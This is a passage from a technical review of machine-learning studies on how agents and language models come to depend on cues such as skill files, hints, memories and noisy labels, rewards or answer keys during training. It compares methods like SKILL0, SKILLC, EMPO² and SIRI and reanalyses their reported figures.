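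Later work showed that training can change the result. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first attempt. On competition mathematics, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before this training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. The reward depended on the correct answers, but the model did not need them as a cue in the test. The 2023 finding therefore applies to models that were only prompted to revise, and is not a general limit on language models.

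### When training without noise works better

Agents trained without noise can outperform agents trained with it, even when both are tested with noise. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, studied 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They added random noise to the probabilities that determine what happens after each move, so that normally impossible events could occur. They then trained some agents in the original game and others in the noisy game, and tested both groups in the noisy game. In many of the variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher, averaged over 500 agents of each kind.

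The result held for two learning methods and two ways of exploring, but not for every game variant. Agents trained with noise tended to do better when they had explored different situations and actions from the agents trained without it. When both had explored much the same ones, training without noise worked as well or better. One likely reason is that noise makes games less consistent to learn from, and each agent had only 1,000 of them.

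This result is compatible with the experiments on unreliable cues. Bono and colleagues changed how the game worked but not what the agent observed, so there was no overly reliable cue for the noise to weaken. Their main agents also stored a separate value for each situation and action, so the results are weak evidence about large neural networks. The study does show that noise can impair learning, and that matching the test conditions is not enough to justify adding it.

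Other evidence that noise generally helps learning is weaker than it appears. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) tested nine kinds of noise at six rates from 1% to 100%, then evaluated the agents without noise. Its main comparison uses the best of these 54 settings for each task and learning method. In Hopper, one method's average score rose from 1,470 without noise to 1,878 with the best setting. But the ten runs without noise had a standard deviation of 786, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 249. Even if noise had no effect, the best of 54 such averages would be expected to reach roughly 2,040, about 2.3 standard errors above 1,470.

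The largest gain, from 1,806 to 3,425 in Walker2d, came from randomly rescaling the reward on 5% of steps and is harder to explain this way. Randomly setting parts of the observation to zero was not the best choice in any of the 15 combinations of task and method.

### Types and rates of corruption

The rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the studies changed different inputs and RoboThink changed the target as well.

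| Study | What changed | Type and rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Past positions | Removed on 50% of examples | Not measured separately |
| De Haan and colleagues | All input variables | Each masked with probability 50% | Helped in 3 of 5 tasks |
| Wen and colleagues | Past observation | Dropout on its values | Lower reward in 5 of 6 tasks |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Sensors | 0 to *n* − 1 of *n* masked at each step | Similar or slightly higher final scores |
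| Qi and colleagues | Whole observation | Blank on 10% of updates | Helped in simple tasks, little benefit or harm on robots |
| Zhang and colleagues | Feedback and target | Replaced on 50% of examples, no feedback on 10% | Success up from 47% to 82% and from 56% to 80% |
| Yoran and colleagues | Retrieved passage | Relevant and irrelevant passages mixed | More robust to irrelevant passages |
| RAFT | Document with the answer | Missing from 0%, 40% or 60% of examples at the best setting | Best rate depended on the questions |
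| Khraishi and Okhrati | Observations, rewards or episode length | Noise at rates of 1% to 100% | Gains in selected best cases |
| Bono and colleagues | Rules of the game | Random noise with standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5 | Training without noise often did better |

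## Experiments that remove hints, skills and memories from language-model agents

RoboThink is designed to make a robot depend on its feedback, but most people who train language-model agents want an agent that can eventually work without its cues. They put skill files, hints or memories in the prompt so that the agent learns faster, then hope to remove them, because long prompts cost money at every step and a search for relevant advice sometimes returns the wrong advice. Their experiments usually remove the cue and rarely corrupt it, so the results show whether performance collapses without the cue but provide little evidence about whether an agent would follow bad advice.

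### Withdrawing skill files in stages

Lu and colleagues used the chores agent that lost 13.3 points without its skill files as a comparison when they tested SKILL0, a method named for the zero skill files in the finished agent's prompt. They trained the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads text and images. Their software draws the skill files and the agent's recent history as a single image to keep the prompt short.

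For the chores in ALFWorld, training has three equal stages. The agent can have up to six skill files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the third, much as a teacher might give a learner less and less help. SKILL0 chooses which files to keep as follows:

1. Every 10 training steps, test the agent on practice tasks that match each file, with skills and without.
2. Subtract the second success rate from the first, and discard any file whose tasks show no gain.
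3. Rank the remaining files by gain, and keep as many as the stage allows.

If the six gains in the second stage were 12, 8, 5, 3, 0 and −2 points, SKILL0 would keep the first three files. Each gain is a cue gap, so SKILL0 measures the model's reliance on the files throughout training. The gaps were small at first because the model had not yet learned to use the advice. They grew as training continued with the files available, then shrank as SKILL0 removed them.

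The table gives the 3B model's success rates at the end of training.

| Files allowed in each stage | With skills | Without skills | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 (SKILL0) | 86.3% | 87.9% | +1.6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% | −13.3 |
| 6, 3, 0, keeping unhelpful files | 81.6% | 78.9% | −2.7 |
| 6, 3, 0, choosing files at random | 76.6% | 62.9% | −13.7 |
| 0, 0, 0 | not tested | 78.9% | |

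Another version, which kept all six files throughout without checking whether they helped, lost 12.3 points on removal.

The random-choice agent has the lowest score without skills. AgentOCR, an earlier method that uses the same image format but no skills, scored 78.2% and can serve as its cue-free baseline. The cue gap then splits into

13.7 = (76.6 − 78.2) + (78.2 − 62.9) = −1.6 + 15.3

This agent did slightly worse with the skills in view than an agent that had never seen them, and 15.3 points worse without them, so missing information explains none of the drop. Lu and colleagues' own run without skills gives almost the same shortfall, 16.0 points.

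This result is also puzzling. If the random-choice run followed the same schedule, its last third had no skill files, and that much practice without a cue should have closed most of the gap. Perhaps 60 training steps were too few to undo the damage from the earlier stages, or perhaps this run was unlucky. The run that kept all its files is easier to interpret, because its agent had never practiced without them.

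### Which chores collapsed

The average for that agent hides very different results on different chores:

| Chore | All files kept, with skills | All files kept, without skills | Never had skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 90.4% | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 69.4% | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| Clean and place | 97.0% | 100.0% | 80.1% |
| Heat and place | 95.2% | 25.8% | 63.6% |
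| Cool and place | 74.1% | 36.7% | 83.2% |
| Move two objects | 81.3% | 85.7% | 61.1% |

The agent seems to have absorbed the advice on cleaning and on moving two objects, since it did as well on those tasks without the files as with them, and about 20 to 25 points better than the agent that never had any. Its performance on heating and cooling tasks collapsed without the files. The overall shortfall of 6.3 points therefore averages large gains and larger losses, and "over-reliance" describes only some of what the agent learned.

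Some of these differences are noise. AgentOCR and the run without skills are nearly the same set-up, and their averages are 0.7 points apart, but they differ by 14.0 points on the lamp chore and 9.7 on heating. The 69-point fall on heating is much too large to be noise. The random-choice agent also fell from 86.7% to 25.0% on heating, so the collapse occurred in two separate runs. It is less certain that the 6.3-point average shortfall is real.

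### Does gradual withdrawal explain the result?

Lu and colleagues argue that removing a few files at a time keeps training stable. If each file changes the average reward by at most δ and the rewards have standard deviation σ, removing n files at once biases the scores by at most nδ/σ. This should stay below ε, the limit on how far one training update can move the policy. With δ = 0.05, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, the maximum bias is 0.125 for one file, which is below ε, and 0.375 for three files, which is above it.

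If this argument is right, removing files in smaller steps should work at least as well as removing them in larger ones. But the five-stage schedule (6, 4, 2, 1 and then 0 files) ended at 71.1% without skills, 16.8 points below the three-stage one. Its shorter last stage (36 training steps instead of 60, if both runs used the full 180) doesn't explain much of the gap, because the agent did just as badly with the skills in view. The cause could be one bad run, or some advantage of the three-stage schedule unrelated to smoothness. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the theory.

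The results outside ALFWorld are more encouraging. WebShop is a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. On its 128 test tasks, the 3B agent trained with SKILL0 succeeded 64.1% of the time with skills and 66.4% without, a difference of three tasks. AgentOCR reached 56.3%. With the 7B model, SKILL0 reached 71.9% with skills and 74.2% without, and AgentOCR reached 59.3%.

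On questions that require a search engine, SKILL0 averaged 40.8% across seven question sets, compared with 34.2% for AgentOCR. Most of that gain came from Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scored 63.7% and AgentOCR scored 24.0%. On the other six sets, the average gain was 1.0 point.

These results all come from small models, with one figure per set-up and no control prompt that replaced the skills with neutral text. A later comparison also casts some doubt on how reliably SKILL0 closes the gap between performance with and without skills. When Lin and colleagues ran it on a text-only 7B model, success on validation tasks stayed well above the no-skill level when the prompt included the skills, and the two curves showed no sign of converging on their own.

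### Paired runs

Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to what they call "internalization blindness". Within an update, SKILL0 uses the same prompt for every attempt at a task, so the update cannot distinguish a success that needed the skill from one that did not. Their method, SKILLC, has the model attempt each task both with and without the skill, and compares these attempts before changing the weights.

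Each attempt's score has two parts. One compares its reward R with all the attempts together, and the other compares it only with attempts that had the same kind of prompt:

score = (R − m)/s + 0.4·[(R − m_c)/s_c ± C]

Here m and s are the overall mean and standard deviation, and m_c and s_c are those for attempts with the same kind of prompt. The correction C grows with the skill's measured benefit and is zero when the skill doesn't help. SKILLC adds C to attempts without the skill and subtracts C from attempts with the skill.

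Suppose three of four attempts succeed with the skill, one of four succeeds without it, and C is 0.5. The scores are then:

| | With skill | Without skill |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.03 | +1.89 |
| Failure | −1.89 | −1.03 |

An unaided success earns nearly twice as much credit as an aided one. This looks like strong pressure to succeed without the skill, but on average most of it cancels. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a small change in the weights would raise p by d, the average push towards that change is

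p·(d/p)·(score for success) − (1 − p)·(d/(1 − p))·(score for failure)

which simplifies to d times the difference between the two scores. That difference is 2.92 in both columns. Adding C to every attempt without the skill raises the scores for success and failure equally, so it leaves the difference unchanged.

The cancellation is not exact, because SKILLC also divides by the length of each attempt and limits large updates. Lin and colleagues report that a smaller correction made learning level off at around 85%, so the correction may still matter. But the calculation suggests that the main benefit comes from having the agent practice without the skill from the beginning. In that respect, SKILLC is a form of cue dropout in which the same task appears with and without the skill.

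The ablations, which each remove one part of the method, fit this reading fairly well. Agents trained with the full method completed 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks without skills. Giving all attempts in an update the same prompt lowered the rate to 87.3%, and scoring both kinds of attempt against a shared average lowered it to 88.4%.

SKILLC also decides how often to supply the skill. It keeps a running estimate Δ of the cue gap on validation tasks and calculates

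g = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/0.1))

share of attempts with the skill = 0.1 + 0.8·(2g − 1)

with a minimum of 0.1. Out of eight attempts, about seven get the skill when the gap is 30 points, four when it is 10 points, and one when it is zero. A skill whose gap falls below zero is gone for good, and a cap of 6, 3 and then 0 active skills removes any that remain. The starting estimate matters a great deal. Setting it too high, at 30 points, lowered the final score to 87.1%, slightly worse than doing without pairs.

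### What pairing gained and cost

Averaged over five runs, SKILLC scored 90.6% on ALFWorld and SKILL0 scored 85.9%. On WebShop, they scored 74.0% and 70.9%. The gains are 4.7 and 3.1 percentage points; Lin and colleagues' abstract gives them as 5.5% and 4.4%, which are relative increases. On the validation tasks, SKILLC's cue gap fell steadily and settled slightly below zero.

The gain varied by task. SKILLC scored 88.9% on moving two objects and SKILL0 scored 55.5%, but on moving one object, the easiest chore, SKILLC scored 88.5% and SKILL0 scored 100%. Lin and colleagues suggest that when an agent is already good at a task, the measured benefit of the skill is too small and noisy to guide the skill's withdrawal.

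SKILLC compares less favorably with GiGPO, a training method that uses no skills. GiGPO scores each attempt against its group, as Group Relative Policy Optimization does, and also compares different actions that the agent took from the same situation. It reached 90.8% on ALFWorld, practically the same as SKILLC, and 72.8% on WebShop. Ordinary group-relative training reached 77.6% on ALFWorld. Skills therefore helped a weaker training method reach a level that GiGPO reached without them, and an agent trained with GiGPO doesn't need to be weaned off skills.

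Pairing also takes more computing time. At step 50, one update took 941 seconds with plain training, 1,078 with SKILL0 and 1,187 with SKILLC. At step 150, the times were 908, 1,035 and 1,095 seconds. SKILLC updates took 21% to 26% longer than plain training and 6% to 10% longer than SKILL0. The paper's text gives SKILLC's overhead at step 150 as 20% over SKILL0, but its timings show that this is the overhead over plain training.

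### Acting with the cue, learning without it

SKILL0 and SKILLC both show the model the same prompt when it acts and when its weights are updated. Another approach lets the agent act with help, then removes the help before the update, so that training directly raises the probability of the same action without help.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this with memories in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*. In their method, EMPO², the agent writes a one-sentence note after each attempt and later receives up to ten relevant notes. One task in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, is to switch on a red light bulb. Without notes, the agent keeps failing because it tries to use the bulb in the hallway, where there isn't one. With a note that the bulb was not in the hallway, it looks in the workshop.

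The agent has its notes in about a quarter of training rounds. In roughly two thirds of those rounds, the update removes the notes and calculates how probable each action would have been without them. If the attempt went well, training makes those actions more probable without the notes.

This deliberately creates the mismatch that made ordinary dropout unstable in reinforcement learning, and it caused instability here too. An action that seems obvious with a note in view can be very improbable without it, and improbable words produce very large gradients. Training sometimes collapsed until the researchers excluded words from the updates if their probability without the note was below a threshold.

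Agents trained with EMPO² and tested without notes averaged 75.9 on ScienceWorld, where scores run from −100 to 100, compared with 33.2 for plain group-relative training. On WebShop, EMPO² succeeded 76.9% of the time, the better version of GiGPO 75.2%, and plain training 66.1%. Liu and colleagues do not report scores with notes on the tasks the agents were trained for, so the cue gap there is unknown. The notes did not produce the whole gain, because EMPO² also gives agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and learning leveled off at a lower level without this bonus.

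In *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its own skills and then learns to do without them. Training has three phases:

1. Train the agent with GiGPO and no skills until it has at least 100 successful attempts to learn from.
2. Have the agent summarize its successes as short skills. Run each task with and without the retrieved skills, half the attempts each way, and keep the skills that help.
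3. Take attempts in which the skills helped, remove the skills from the prompt, and train the agent to produce the same actions.

The third phase copies only the commands the agent issued, not its written reasoning. This is a sensible precaution, since the vision-language agents in the first section kept mentioning guidance after it was removed. SIRI also gives more weight to actions that led to better results than the alternatives, and no weight to those that led to worse ones.

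After the second phase, the agent succeeded on 80.5% of WebShop tasks with skills and 71.9% without them. After the third phase, it succeeded on 81.3% without skills. These rates correspond to 103, 92 and 104 successes on 128 test tasks, so copying the actions recovered the full benefit of the skills. On ALFWorld, the final agent scored 93.0% without skills, 2.2 points above GiGPO. These figures come from a single random seed, but the method also raised the WebShop success rate of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, from 65.0% to 72.7%.

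### Hints only where the model is stuck

If a model can already solve a question some of the time, it doesn't need a hint and may come to depend on one. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give hints only when every attempt at a mathematics question fails. In their method, SAGE, the model reads a reference solution and writes itself a short plan. If every attempt still fails, it writes a more detailed plan, up to three levels of detail.

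Starting with the weakest hint also helps learning, because a group of attempts is most likely to contain both right and wrong answers when the success rate is one half. If a hint raises the success rate to 95%, all eight attempts will be right about 66% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question. The same can happen without a hint, when all eight attempts are wrong.

As the model improved, fewer questions needed hints, so SAGE withdrew them without a fixed schedule. The table shows average accuracy without hints on six mathematics tests.

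| Model | Before training | Plain training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

The gains over plain training are small, between 1.2 and 2.0 points, and each figure is the best of several checkpoints. Training the 7B model also took 2.3 times as long as plain training. A faster version, which chooses the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and kept about two thirds of the gain for that model. For the weakest model, the share of training questions that never produced a right answer fell from 40.2% to 30.0%, which fits the idea that hints help by making hard questions usable.

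Liao and colleagues also tested a variant of SAGE that removes the hint before the update, as EMPO² and SIRI do. On a set of very hard questions, this lowered average accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%. The results probably differ because the methods copy different things. SIRI copies short commands, and only from attempts that the skills improved. EMPO² ignores the words that would be most improbable without the notes. The SAGE variant had no such protection, and a long mathematical solution may depend on its hint in many places. Removing the cue before an update seems to work when the model could plausibly have produced the same behavior without the cue.

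Xia and colleagues' measure of hint reliance, ρ, captures exactly this plausibility. Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints. That model sees the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and it loses reward if its hint gives away the answer. Otherwise its reward is

(chance of a mixed group) × e^(−ρ/T)

where ρ is the reliance per word or word fragment, counted as zero if negative, and T is a constant that sets how heavily reliance counts.

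Suppose one hint makes four of eight attempts succeed and has ρ/T = 1. Its reward is 0.99 × 0.37 = 0.37. Another makes seven of eight succeed and has ρ/T = 0.2, for a reward of 0.66 × 0.82 = 0.54. The second hint earns a higher reward, even though it is less likely to produce a mixed group, because the model might have written the resulting solutions unaided. Like SAGE, HiLL keeps the hint in the prompt during the update. Xia and colleagues report that HiLL outperformed both plain training and earlier hint methods across several benchmarks.

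### A cue gap is not proof of harm

He and colleagues describe the drop from 80.5% to 71.9% in SIRI's second phase as a critical overreliance on the skills. The cue-free baseline suggests otherwise. GiGPO, the method they used for the first phase, scores 72.8% by itself, so the gap splits into

8.6 = (80.5 − 72.8) + (72.8 − 71.9) = 7.7 + 0.9

Almost the entire gap comes from the benefit of having the skills. The remaining 0.9 points are about one task in 128, and Liu and colleagues report a spread of 3.2 points for the same GiGPO score. The agent lost essentially nothing by training with skills, probably because half of its attempts in that phase had none. In theory, cue dropout should produce this fallback.

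The third phase taught the agent to do equally well without the skills in its prompt, so the 7.7-point difference did not come from information that the agent could get only from the prompt. A cue-free baseline shows what one training method achieves without the cue, and a better method may achieve more.

The size of the gap and the harm done by training with the cue can vary independently:

| Training | Cue gap | Score without cue, minus cue-free baseline |
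|---|---|---|
| All skill files kept throughout | 13.3 | −6.3 |
| SIRI, before copying actions | 8.6 | −0.9 |
| MemHarness | 2.2 | +6.6 |
| Skill files withdrawn 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | −0.8 | −7.8 |
| SKILL0, withdrawn 6, 3, 0 | −1.6 | +9.0 |

MemHarness, which trains an agent with a memory, scored 85.2 with the memory and 83.0 without it, while plain training scored 76.4. Training with the memory therefore helped even when the memory was later removed. The five-stage schedule left no meaningful gap between scores with and without help, but it produced a worse agent.

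A memory can also be worth keeping. Liu and colleagues moved agents trained with EMPO² to new kinds of science task and let them collect notes without changing their weights. Before they had any notes, these agents already outscored agents from plain training. Across three moves, their scores then rose by an average of 136% within ten rounds. Much of the gap between their scores with and without notes came from facts about the new task that earlier training could not have supplied. Removing the notes to shrink that gap would have made the agents worse, unless the notes were misleading.

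## Experiments with noisy labels and noisy rewards

A finished agent normally never reads labels or rewards, so researchers can't test its dependence on them by taking them away, as they can with a skill file. Instead, they corrupt the labels or rewards with noise during training and look at what the model learns. A model that learns wrong labels as easily as right ones is not checking them against other evidence. Trainers can also add such noise as a remedy, hoping that the finished model will depend less on the signal than it would after clean training.

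### The feedback–truth gap

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026) argue in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap* that a learner favors feedback over truth whenever it absorbs feedback faster than it can work out the truth. They call the resulting gap inevitable.

Their mathematical model consists of two running averages. One follows the feedback at a rate a_fast, and the other follows the true state of the world at a slower rate a_slow. If the true state changes by an amount D, the gap t steps later is

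gap(t) = D(exp(−a_slow·t) − exp(−a_fast·t))

Each exponential is the distance one average still has to cover. The table uses a_fast = 0.5, a_slow = 0.1 and D = 1.

| Steps after the change | Distance left, feedback average | Distance left, truth average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.905 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.670 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.368 | 0.361 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

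The gap peaks at 0.535 when t = ln(5)/0.4, or about 4 steps, and then shrinks. While it lasts, the average that follows feedback is closer to the new state than the average that follows the truth, which fits poorly with describing the learner as misled by feedback.

The gap is inevitable only because the model assumes two different rates. If a_fast is larger than a_slow, the first exponential is always larger than the second. The model starts with feedback that is wrong with probability ε, but ε does not appear in the formula, which gives the same gap for perfect feedback. If ε is kept in the calculation, the feedback average settles at 1 − ε. With 20% noise, the two averages then end up 0.2 apart even if their rates are equal, although Schonfeld and Wisnia conclude that equal rates remove the gap. The model also feeds the true state directly to the slow average, and no real learner has that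 information.

### What the networks and people did

For neural networks, Schonfeld and Wisnia define the gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on separate validation examples with correct labels. This is the usual measure of overfitting, and it contains no information about the two rates. If 40% of the training labels were wrong, a network that had learned the truth perfectly would score 60% on the training examples and 100% on the validation examples, so its gap would be negative.

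When the researchers randomized 40% of the labels in small tables of data, ordinary networks gradually memorized the wrong labels, and the gap grew until training ended, whereas the formula predicts that it fades. The formula also predicts a gap with clean labels, but in the experiments that gap disappeared.

At 40% noise, ordinary networks showed a measurable gap on 73% of 30 datasets. With co-teaching, a method that screens out suspicious training examples, this fell to 23%, and median validation accuracy rose from 64.6% to 80.6%. In the largest experiment, which had 2,700 runs on 30 datasets, a network with limited capacity to memorize beat the ordinary network on 93% of datasets at 40% noise and on 57% with clean labels. These remedies worked by limiting the damage from noise.

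The human data come from 292 people aged 8 to 30, who repeatedly chose between two options. One option gave a reward more often, and the two occasionally swapped roles without warning. The gap here is the share of choices that earned a reward minus the share that were correct. It rose after each swap, peaked within about five choices and faded over 15 to 20. Almost everyone (99.3%) went back to reliably choosing the better option.

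This measure rises whenever people make more mistakes, whatever the cause. Schonfeld and Wisnia give the chance of a reward as 75% for the better option and 25% for the other. If a person is correct a fraction q of the time, the average gap is

(0.25 + 0.5q) − q = 0.25 − 0.5q

When q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after a swap, the gap rises from −0.20 to +0.20. Any learner that takes a few choices to detect the swap would produce this rise.

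*Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty changes with age, gives different odds for the same task, with the wrong option never rewarded. These odds fit Schonfeld and Wisnia's own figure of 17.1% misleading outcomes better, since that figure would follow if people chose correctly 68% of the time and a quarter of those choices went unrewarded. With these odds, the gap is −0.25q, which also rises whenever q falls.

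With these odds, a failure is as strong evidence against an option as in the earlier two-lever example, so someone who is 99% sure of an option should switch only after four failures in a row. A gap that peaks within about five choices is roughly what careful reasoning would produce, so it is not evidence that people trusted feedback too much.

All 292 people had a positive gap score, but random fluctuation would produce one for nearly anyone, because the score averages only the positive part of the gap, measured from its level before the swap. Schonfeld and Wisnia measured recovery by the number of choices it took, which had a correlation of +0.20 with the gap. People with larger gaps therefore recovered slightly more slowly, not faster as Schonfeld and Wisnia report.

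The third experiment used recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people as they learned from rewards and punishments. Schonfeld and Wisnia trained simple classifiers to predict from the recordings whether the feedback was good and whether the person had expected to be right. They used the expectation as a stand-in for whether the choice was correct, which the recordings did not show. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feedback classifier scored only 0.006 higher than the expectation classifier in the reward task and 0.038 higher in the punishment task, and neither difference was statistically significant.

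The study measures people's behavioral commitment to feedback as the rate of repeating a choice after a good outcome minus the rate of switching after a bad one. A person who ignored feedback and always made the same choice would score 1, the maximum, while a person who always repeated a choice after a good outcome and switched after a bad one would score 0. The average scores of 0.57 and 0.63 therefore show persistence, which could come from trusting feedback or from ignoring it.

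### Repeated errors and fresh ones

Schonfeld and Wisnia attribute people's recovery to active regulation that ordinary networks lack. A simpler explanation is that the networks and the people faced different kinds of error. The networks saw the same wrong labels on every pass through the data and could counter them only with what they had learned from other examples. People saw a new outcome after every choice, so they could soon tell from a run of failures that the better option had changed. A simple running average would also recover under those conditions.

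An older experiment shows how much this difference matters for agents that learn from reward. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) divided the possible situations in a simulated task into three regions. With a set probability p, they multiplied the reward in a region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each random seed, which fixes the starting conditions of an episode, had its own multipliers, and these stayed the same every time the agent replayed that seed. They trained agents on one seed or on 100, then tested them with the original reward.

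With one seed, agents learned the corrupted reward. With 100 seeds, they could not memorize all the random numbers, so they learned the true reward instead, until p reached 1 and performance collapsed. The average multiplier over many seeds explains both results:

(1 − p)·1 + p·0 = 1 − p

At p = 0.5, every region's average reward is half its true reward, so the best policy does not change. At p = 1, every region's average reward is zero, so there is no best policy to learn.

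The same thing happened when a simulated arm threw a ball and when an agent balanced a pole on a cart. The pole task is weaker evidence, because a policy that keeps the pole up to collect any positive reward, even a random one, also does well on the original task.

### Flipping a code verifier's verdicts

People who train language models often use many different questions, which is closer to using 100 seeds than one. Rad and colleagues tested their analysis of noisy rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They corrupted the verifier's verdicts at random while holding J at a chosen value. J is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

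| J | Wrong programs that passed | Right programs that failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 (strict) | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 (lenient) | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

At J = 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with perfect verdicts. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so more training might have closed the gap. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares several kinds of noise and several model families, again with limited training. Its results also fit the idea that noise mainly slows learning as long as the verdicts remain informative.

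The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that, early in training, accuracy should fall about 30% as fast as it rises with the lenient verifier. They suggest the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero. Correct answers that ran too long would then also have scored zero, lowering J further.

### Wrong answer keys

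While random flips give the same answer different rewards at different times, a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of error with models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. For up to 90% of the training questions, they replaced the correct answer with the wrong answer the model gave most often.

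When up to 30% of the answers in the answer key were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a correct key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama's results in these subjects worsened when 50% or more were wrong. So did Qwen's results on puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points), probably because such puzzles are rarer in its training text.

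Learning from a key that is 70% wrong is less mysterious than it sounds, because the errors don't agree with each other. On a question with a wrong key, right answers earn nothing, and only the wrong answers that match the key earn a reward. If these are a fraction s of all wrong answers, J is −s on that question. The average over all questions is

0.3·1 − 0.7·s

which is positive as long as s is below 43%. If the model can improve on many questions by using the same sound method, the correct 30% of the key keeps rewarding that method, while each wrong entry rewards a different mistake.

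A model without such a method has to learn question by question, so wrong answers are as easy to learn as right ones. Llama seems to have learned this way, since its training reward in mathematics rose along nearly the same curve however many answers were wrong. In a separate experiment with only eight correctly labeled questions, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest training reward in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. A language model acting as judge also found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers less often, apparently because Llama had memorized many of the answers.

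To test whether earlier learning caused the difference, Rahman and colleagues trained the untuned Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on solutions that included all the reasoning. After this preparation, reward training improved the model substantially even with an answer key that was 70% wrong. Fine-tuning on the reasoning without the extra text led to no meaningful gain, and the extra text followed by fine-tuning on final solutions alone led to a modest one. A Llama model can therefore acquire tolerance of wrong labels before reward training begins.

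Some of the answers in the wrong keys may have been correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a similar key, in which every answer was supposed to be a mistake made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a sample of 20 answers, eight were correct. Some questions had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognize a correct answer in a different format. A full check removed 16.4% of the key. If Rahman and colleagues' keys had the same flaw to the same extent, the share of wrong answers would be about 59% instead of 70%.

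A model trained on a wrong answer key, with the right answers removed, scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on a clean key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily from 1.5% with a tenth of the labels wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong. With half the labels wrong, five modified training methods did about as well as the standard one. One of the five corrects rewards for known error rates. This works in theory if errors are random, but these errors depended on the question.

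Human mistakes in training data were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models were each 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

A reward can also be unrelated to the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 after training with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey.

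The errors that Zhu and Kang found undermine the experiments with wrong answer keys in *Spurious Rewards*. They present their results as a refutation, but they didn't test the coin-toss reward. A coin toss doesn't use an answer key, so right answers hidden in the key can't have affected it. Zhu and Kang's own random condition replaced each correct answer with a random one, such as a number between 1 and 1,000. This rewarded only responses that happened to match the random answer, and it lowered accuracy below the starting model's.

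In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested random rewards and wrong answer keys on two models and several kinds of task. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500; Operation, a set of reasoning problems designed to need little background knowledge; and BBH, a mixed set of harder reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong answer key |
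|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 38.6% | 49.1% | 32.1% | 30.2% |

Random rewards gave Qwen 55% of the gain from correct rewards on MATH-500. Much of this may come from learning the required answer format, because rewarding format alone raised the score to 55.3%. But on Operation, rewarding format alone gave a score of 37.2%, compared with 53.6% for random rewards.

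The comparison between families is also uneven, because Wu and colleagues used a Qwen model that had only general training and a Llama model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Rahman and colleagues made the same choice in their main experiments. An untuned model has more to gain from learning how to answer, even if its reward is unrelated to correctness.

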